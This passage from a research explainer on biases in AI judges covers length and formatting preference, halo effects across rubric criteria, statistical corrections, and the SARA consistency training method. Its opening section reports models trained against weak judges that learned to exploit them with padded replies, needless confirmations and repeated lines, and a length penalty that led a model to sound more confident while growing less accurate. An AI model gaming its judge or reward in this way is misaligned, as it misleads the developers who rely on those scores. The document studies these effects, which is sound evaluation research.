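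Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RLAR*, tested the effect of a judge's rewards more directly by training two small models with GPT-5's scores as the reward. Both models' answers became longer, by 33% for Llama 3.1 8B and 37% for Qwen3 8B. The models' average scores also rose, and Qwen's maths results improved greatly, so some of the extra length was probably useful reasoning.

Another version of Llama was trained with rewards that an AI agent chose to suit each kind of question, such as a program that checks the final answer to a maths problem. Its average score was higher than that of the version trained on GPT-5's verdicts (41.7 compared with 39.9), and its answers were 7% shorter than before training. GPT-5 still gave the version trained on its own verdicts higher marks for conversation (71.3 compared with 67.0). That version wrote longer answers, and if GPT-5 had been the only judge,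 nobody could have told how much of its lead reflected better conversation.

Weak judges are easier to exploit. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), researchers trained a model to reply as a person would in conversation, using a judge with only 3 billion parameters. The model learned to write implausibly long replies, confirm details that nobody had questioned and repeat recent lines word for word. These tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, which was too expensive to use in training.

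### Correcting for length

One remedy leaves the judge alone and corrects the leaderboard. AlpacaEval, another leaderboard with an LLM judge, used to have the problem that a model could win more often just by writing more. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) introduced a statistical correction. It fits a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts, which in outline is

P(judge prefers the model's answer) = σ(*a* + *b·d* + *c*)

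where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a probability. The term *a* stands for the model's general strength against a fixed baseline model, *d* for the difference in length between the two answers, *b* for how strongly length sways the verdict, and *c* for how the model does on the particular instruction. The corrected win rate is the average probability with *d* set to 0, as if both answers were equally long.

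Suppose that for some model *a* + *c* is 0.2 and *b·d* is 0.8 on every question (these numbers are invented). The judge prefers its answers with probability σ(1.0), or 73%. Removing the length term *b·d* lowers this to σ(0.2), or 55%, so most of the model's apparent lead came from writing longer answers.

According to *RainbowPO* (2024), the length correction raised the correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking and Chatbot Arena's from .93 to .98. But the regression doesn't separate padding from useful content, so a model whose answers are longer because they contain more loses credit it deserved. The closer match with human votes suggests that this problem was smaller than the length bias, since people can also reward length when it is useful. The method doesn't correct for formatting or citations, and it makes the overall ranking fairer but not the individual verdicts.

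### Making the judge more careful

Another approach is to have the judge reason before it decides. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, ran a small model, Qwen3 4B, with its reasoning mode on and off. When another model padded the worse answer, consistency was 83% with reasoning and 74% without. Zhou and colleagues also credit reasoning for the robustness of some of their judges, but their evidence is weaker because they compare different models. Kimi K2, which they don't count as a reasoning model, lost 13% of its correct verdicts to length, while the reasoning model o4-mini lost 31%.

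Soumik compared nine strategies, including a plain prompt, step-by-step reasoning, a rubric, running each pair in both orders, voting among several runs or models, and combinations of these. Step-by-step reasoning reduced the preference for Markdown from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4. No strategy reduced verbosity bias for all the judges. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o went from no real preference (−0.04) to a preference for longer answers (+0.26).

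This seems to contradict Jayarao and colleagues, but in their test the padded answer was worse, and for many questions it was wrong, so a judge could discover this by working through the problem. The two answers in Soumik's test were meant to be equally good, so the judge had no error to find, and reasoning may have given it grounds to call the longer answer more thorough. If so, reasoning helps more when there is a fact to check than when two answers are close in quality.

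Better agreement with people doesn't prove that a halo has gone. In Soumik's tests on MT-Bench, a set of answers that people have compared in pairs, combining reasoning, a rubric and both orders of the answers raised Claude's agreement with human verdicts from 58.0% to 69.5%, the largest gain on that benchmark. Yet Claude's preference for Markdown rose slightly, from 0.68 to 0.73. (Soumik says in one place that three gains survive a correction for multiple tests and in another that two do, but this gain is in both counts.) He recommends giving all answers the same format before judging, much like deleting an author's name. That makes sense unless layout is one of the things to be judged.

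Moon and colleagues asked the judge to write test cases before giving its verdict on code. The effect of random variable names on wrong programs shrank from 11.7 to 7.4 percentage points, but the judge's average accuracy on unaltered code fell from 72% to 67%.

### Training the bias away

Zhou and colleagues trained judges on examples in which a worse answer has a tempting feature, such as a fake reference. A small Qwen judge trained with these examples lost 10.8% of its correct verdicts to the 12 biases, compared with 20.7% after the same training without the examples. It scored 0.7 to 3.7 points lower on four general tests of judging, and adding more of the examples mostly made the drop larger.

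The trained judge was also right more often on the altered pairs (77.4%) than on the originals (72.1%). A judge that had only learned to ignore the cues should do about equally well on both. In nearly all the altered pairs, the worse answer has the cue, so this judge may have learned to count length and references against an answer, which would be a horn effect. A test in which the better answer sometimes has the cue would show whether it has.

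Removing one bias can also strengthen another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small Llama model with a reward model, which is a model trained to give scores, not a prompted judge. They subtracted a penalty for length:

corrected reward = original reward − λ × (number of tokens / 100)

Tokens are the words and word fragments that a model writes, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The answers became shorter, as intended, but the model also expressed more confidence and became less accurate on open-ended trivia questions, though not on multiple-choice ones. Training without the penalty left its confidence and accuracy unchanged, so the penalty was responsible.

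A test on a fixed set of answers can't reveal the new problem, which appears only in what the model writes after training. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on removing such biases and found that none reported enough evidence to show that its method had removed a bias without strengthening another or lowering quality. They recommend using the corrected reward to train at least two models or to select among their answers, and then measuring length, confidence and flattery in the results as well as correctness.

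## When the rating of one quality spills into another

Scoring against a rubric is another possible source of halo, because a judge's assessment of one criterion can influence its score for the next. A developer can delete an author's name or standardise the formatting before judging, but can't hide an essay's grammar from a judge that has to mark it.

### Damaging one quality at a time

Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, tested for this kind of spillover with edits that each damage one quality of a text. They defined 11 criteria, such as grammaticality, coherence and simplicity, and devised 18 kinds of edit. One adds spelling mistakes, another scrambles the sentence order, and another makes a summary contradict its source. GPT-4 applied the edits to 1,000 texts. Forty people then looked at a sample and judged which criteria each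 edit should affect.

GPT-3.5 scored the original and edited texts from 1 to 5, on one criterion at a time. The table shows how far its scores fell on average.

| Edit | Grammar | Coherence | Simplicity | Agreement with source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistakes | 3.65 | 1.16 | 1.30 | 1.22 |
| Contradicting the source | 2.78 | 2.91 | 2.54 | 3.68 |
| Sentences in the wrong order | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.14 |

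A contradiction lowered a summary's grammar score by 2.78 points, even though a summary can get the story wrong and still be grammatical. Spelling mistakes lowered the coherence score far more than putting the sentences in the wrong order did. Some loss may be fair, since misspellings can make a text harder to follow, but sentence order is part of coherence. GPT-3.5 seems to have based its coherence scores largely on things other than coherence.

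GPT-4 was better at noticing the intended damage but also lowered more of the unrelated scores. Telling the judges to consider only the given criterion helped slightly and unreliably, as did having them list the errors first or check their own evaluations. The problem remained even when Hu and colleagues left the criterion blank, which suggests that the judges penalised bad grammar and contradictions whatever the prompt asked about.

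Newer judges may be better at telling qualities apart. In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested Gemini 3 Flash on 100 synthetic chatbot conversations, some of which combine good and bad qualities, such as a natural-sounding answer that is factually wrong. A judge that relied on its overall impression would misjudge many of these. Gemini matched the reference label for factual accuracy 87% of the time. On the four criteria with graded scales, it came within one step of the label 85% to 93% of the time but matched it exactly only 38% to 58% of the time, so a smaller halo effect could still be present.

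### Five criteria that rise and fall together

Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, looked for the problem in ordinary, unedited answers. They returned to Arena-Hard-Auto, the leaderboard on which style scores had correlated almost perfectly with overall scores. Four judges each scored the same five criteria and overall quality in a single reply. Although the judges were prompted not to mix the criteria, the rank correlation averaged over the judges was above .93 for most pairs of criteria.

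A strong halo would produce this result, but much of the correlation may be real. The models on the leaderboard ranged from GPT-4 to OPT-125M, a tiny model from 2022 whose answers are probably bad in almost every way.

The researchers also checked whether the judges' overall scores followed from their scores on the five criteria. They fitted a regression,

overall score = *β*₀ + *β*₁ × correctness + … + *β*₅ × style + *ε*

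where each *β* after *β*₀ is the weight of one criterion and *ε* is the part of the overall score that the criteria don't explain. They also tried a more flexible version with squares and products of the scores, which explained only 2 to 4 percentage points more. The table shows how much of the variance in overall scores remained unexplained.

| Judge | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
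| GPT-4o mini | 26.2% | not tested |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44.6% | not tested |
| QwQ 32B | 60.0–60.6% | 51.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 87.4–90.5% | 70.8% |

DeepSeek-R1's high percentages mean that its overall verdicts depended mostly on something other than its criterion scores, such as features outside the rubric or chance. The percentages don't measure halo, because if a judge copied a single impression into all six scores, the criterion scores would correlate perfectly and fully explain the overall verdict.

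Some of this variance may be harmless, because the prompt asked the judges to weight each criterion to suit the task, and a single regression can't capture weights that change from question to question. DeepSeek-R1 without reasoning also failed to give a readable score in 13% to 17% of cases, and the researchers counted those cases as ties.

### Measuring residual halo in essay marks

Separating a halo effect from real quality requires an estimate of how good each text is. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Veerendra Kumar Sunkavalli estimated this by combining the marks of many raters. Twelve models marked 977 practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam. Each model gave an essay up to 200 points on each of five competencies in a single call, and repeated this three times.

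Sunkavalli then fitted a many-facet Rasch model, a standard tool for studying human examiners:

log(*P*ₖ / *P*ₖ₋₁) = *θ* − *α* − *δ* − *ρ* − *τ*ₖ

*P*ₖ is the probability that a judge gives mark *k*, and *P*ₖ₋₁ is the probability that it gives the next mark down. The higher mark becomes more likely as the essay's quality (*θ*) rises, and less likely when the judge is more severe (*α*) or the competency is harder (*δ*). The term *ρ* allows for differences between repetitions, and *τ*ₖ for differences between steps on the scale.

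The Rasch model gives an expected mark for each competency, and the residual is the actual mark minus the expected mark. For example, if an essay's expected mark is 120 for both grammar and argument, and the judge gives 160 for both, each residual is +40 (these marks are invented). Residual halo is the average correlation between the residuals for different competencies, after putting them on a common scale. It is positive if a judge that marks an essay higher than expected on one competency tends to do the same on the others.

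This measure can miss a halo that all the judges share. If an elegant opening leads all twelve to give extra marks, the Rasch model treats those marks as part of the essay's quality. The measure can also count a reasonable disagreement as halo, because a judge that rightly rates an essay higher than the others do on every competency will have positive residuals on all of them.

The twelve judges' residual halo averaged .264 and ranged from .15 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 to .49 for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite. Sunkavalli compared them with trained human raters who had marked two sets of English-language school essays. The human raters' residual halo was .00 to .07 on one set and .26 on the other, with a combined baseline of .148. The models' average exceeded this baseline by .116, just over the margin of .10 that Sunkavalli had set in advance.

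However, the models and the humans had marked different essays, in different languages and on different criteria. Sunkavalli therefore had 11 of the models mark the English essays on the same traits as the human raters and analysed all the marks for each set together, which reversed the result.

| Essays | Models, range | Models, median | Two human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| First English set | .07–.36 | .19 | .36 and .47 |
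| Second English set | .27–.58 | .37 | .53 and .59 |

No model had a higher residual halo than either human on the first set. On the second set, two models fell between the humans, and the other nine were below both.

Sunkavalli still considers the question unresolved. The second comparison was not originally planned. It followed a review that pointed out the mismatch, and it might not have been run if the first result had favoured the models.

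The values also depend heavily on which raters are in the analysis. The same human raters had a residual halo of .00 to .26 when Sunkavalli analysed their marks alone, but .36 to .59 when the models' marks were included. This is probably because the 11 models outnumber the two humans, so the estimate of each essay's quality mostly reflects the models' marks. A human who disagrees with that estimate may differ from it on every trait, which looks like a halo. If so, including the models biased the comparison against the humans. Sunkavalli calls for a new study, planned in advance, in which models and humans mark the same essays on the same traits.

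### Effects on essay grading

A halo effect can distort a pupil's marks for separate skills without changing the total. Suppose a pupil deserves 180 for argument and 80 for grammar, but a halo effect changes the marks to 150 and 110. The total is still 260, but the gap has shrunk from 100 points to 40, so the pupil may not realise how much the grammar needs work.

Correlation with human marks, the usual check on an automated grader, doesn't reveal this spillover. In Sunkavalli's audit, Nova 2 Lite had more than three times the residual halo of Claude Sonnet 4.5 (.49 compared with .15), but their total marks correlated almost equally well with the human totals (.50 and .51).

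Correlations with human marks for individual skills can also mislead. In *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment*, Bannò, Knill and Gales (2026) asked models to give an overall score to writing by second-language learners. These scores correlated strongly with human marks for individual skills, in some cases more strongly than the scores models gave when asked about the skill itself. A model's grammar scores could therefore agree well with human grammar marks even if the model had not assessed grammar separately. Sunkavalli recommends checking whether the differences between a pupil's marks are right, as well as the total.

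Correcting a judge's severity doesn't remove its halo. The twelve judges differed in severity, with average totals up to 219 points apart out of 1,000. Comparing a judge's marks with human marks on a sample of essays shows how many points to add or subtract, but applying the same correction to every essay leaves the distorted profiles unchanged. Averaging repeated runs doesn't help either if the halo is the same each time.

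### Judging each criterion separately

An obvious remedy is to judge each quality separately, so that the judge never sees its other verdicts. Autorubric, Rao and Callison-Burch's software for judging with rubrics, does this by default.

Sunkavalli tested the remedy with six cheaper judges on 125 essays. The median residual halo fell from .31 to .16, and five of the six judges improved. Random variation between separate calls weakens correlations, so it may account for some of the drop. Separate calls can't prevent every halo, because the judge still reads the whole text. In the experiment with damaged texts, GPT-3.5 was given only one criterion at a time but still lowered its grammar scores for factual contradictions.

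Judging each criterion separately may make little difference to a leaderboard. When Feuer and colleagues had judges assess correctness, conciseness and style in isolation on Arena-Hard-Auto, the scores changed greatly but the ranking of the models stayed largely the same. A stable ranking is enough if the only question is which model is better, but it doesn't show that the scores on each criterion are right.

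There is also little evidence that separate judging makes verdicts more accurate. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* compares the two methods on nine sets of material with human ratings. It uses three judges, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which makes 27 comparisons. Accuracy differed reliably in only four of them:

- On essays by English learners, joint judging was more accurate by 5.9 percentage points for Luna and 6.1 for Gemini.
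- On long answers to questions, separate judging was more accurate by 5.3 points for Luna.
- On replies by AI assistants, separate judging was more accurate by 4.5 points for Gemini.

Only the two essay results remain significant after the main correction for the number of comparisons. Joint judging did better on essays even though halo effects are a familiar problem there. One reason may be that both judges were too harsh, and joint judging made them more lenient. The human marks may also contain a halo, in which case a judge with a similar halo would agree with them more often.

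Switching methods changed 12% to 24% of the verdicts, depending on the judge. But repeating identical joint requests on a sample changed 7% to 14%, so much of the difference was due to chance.

A newer multilingual test, *PRIMEAPE* (2026), is less favourable to separate judging. When twelve judges had to give reasons for their verdicts, they scored on average 3.0 points lower in separate calls than in joint ones on macro-F1, an accuracy measure that gives rare verdicts as much weight as common ones. Without reasons, the difference was 0.2 points. Having to give reasons lowered the average score in separate calls and raised it in joint ones. The gain came largely from judges that otherwise often failed to return a valid verdict.

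Judging each criterion separately adds less cost than the number of requests suggests. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, it took 4.9 times as many requests as judging them together but cost only 1.2 to 1.8 times as much, mainly because the judge has to reason about each criterion either way. The extra cost is easiest to justify when someone, such as a pupil, will use the individual marks.

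### Rubric interference

Joint judging can also change verdicts in ways that aren't halo effects. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) introduces the term rubric interference for any change in the verdict on one criterion that comes from the other criteria in the prompt. A judge free of interference would satisfy

*M*(*c*, *R*)[*r*] = *M*(*c*, *R*′)[*r*]

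where *M* is the judge, *c* is the conversation, and *R* and *R*′ are any two lists that contain the criterion *r*. In other words, the verdict on *r* should be the same whichever list it appears in.

The researchers compared joint and separate verdicts on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, using up to ten criteria per conversation. For Qwen3-32B, the two methods agreed on 88.7% of individual criteria, but all the verdicts matched in only 36% of conversations. One changed verdict is enough to prevent a full match, so if verdicts changed independently at this rate, only about 30% of conversations with ten criteria would match completely. Random variation between runs doesn't explain all the changes, since repeated runs with different random seeds agreed at least 98% of the time.

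Interference is broader than halo because it can occur without one favourable quality influencing the judgment of another. On ResearchQA, a set of scientific questions, changing the order of the criteria altered at least one of Qwen3-14B's verdicts in about 74% of cases. Adding criteria from unrelated conversations also changed verdicts.

Interference can also move scores in opposite directions, whereas a halo would tend to move them in the same direction. In one example from FLASK, a set of general instructions, Qwen3-14B judged an answer about business ethics. It gave the answer 3 out of 5 for both comprehension and factuality when it judged them separately, but 4 for comprehension and 2 for factuality when it judged them together.

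### Training judges to be consistent

To reduce interference, the researchers developed a training method called Self-Anchored Rubric Alignment (SARA). It trains a judge to assess each criterion in a joint call as it would in a separate one, without any human labels:

1. The judge, called the student, assesses all the criteria in one reply, with a section of analysis for each.
2. A second copy of the judge, the teacher, receives each section with only the relevant criterion in the prompt. It calculates how likely each possible next word would be at every point in the section.
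3. Training moves the student's probabilities closer to the teacher's.
4. The teacher then changes very slightly to follow the student. Its new weights are 99.9% its old ones and 0.1% the student's.

The quantity that training reduces is

*L* = *L*(distill) + 0.4 × *L*(preserve)

The first term measures how far the student's analysis differs from what the teacher would write if given only one criterion. The second term covers the verdicts and formatting, for which the teacher is given all the criteria, and keeps the student from drifting too far from its usual output. During training, the researchers also shuffle the criteria and sometimes add irrelevant ones.

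The table shows the share of cases in which all the joint verdicts matched the separate ones, before and after training.

| Judge | HealthBench | ResearchQA | FLASK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 22% → 34% | 22% → 59% | 41% → 52% |
| Qwen3-14B | 34% → 38% | 23% → 52% | 41% → 55% |
| Qwen3-32B | 36% → 36% | 25% → 42% | 41% → 59% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8% → 18% | 12% → 34% | 24% → 41% |

Every result improved except Qwen3-32B's on HealthBench. Some of the benefit carried over to new material. After Qwen3-14B was trained only on ResearchQA, its joint and separate verdicts agreed on 82% of individual criteria in FLASK, up from 72% before training.

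More consistent verdicts aren't necessarily more accurate. A judge that gave every answer full marks would be perfectly consistent. SARA treats the separate verdicts as the standard, so if a separate verdict is wrong, SARA trains the judge to repeat the mistake in joint calls.

Training may have made Qwen3-8B's joint verdicts less accurate. On HealthBench, the researchers used GPT-4.1's verdicts as a reference. Before training, Qwen3-8B agreed with GPT-4.1 more often when it judged criteria together (77.3%) than when it judged them separately (72.9%). Training brought its joint verdicts closer to its separate ones, and their agreement with GPT-4.1 fell to 73.1%. For the other three judges, agreement rose by 0.4 to 2.9 points. GPT-4.1 can be wrong, so these figures are only a rough guide to accuracy. Related criteria may also draw a judge's attention to something it would otherwise miss, and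 SARA doesn't distinguish this useful influence from harmful influence.
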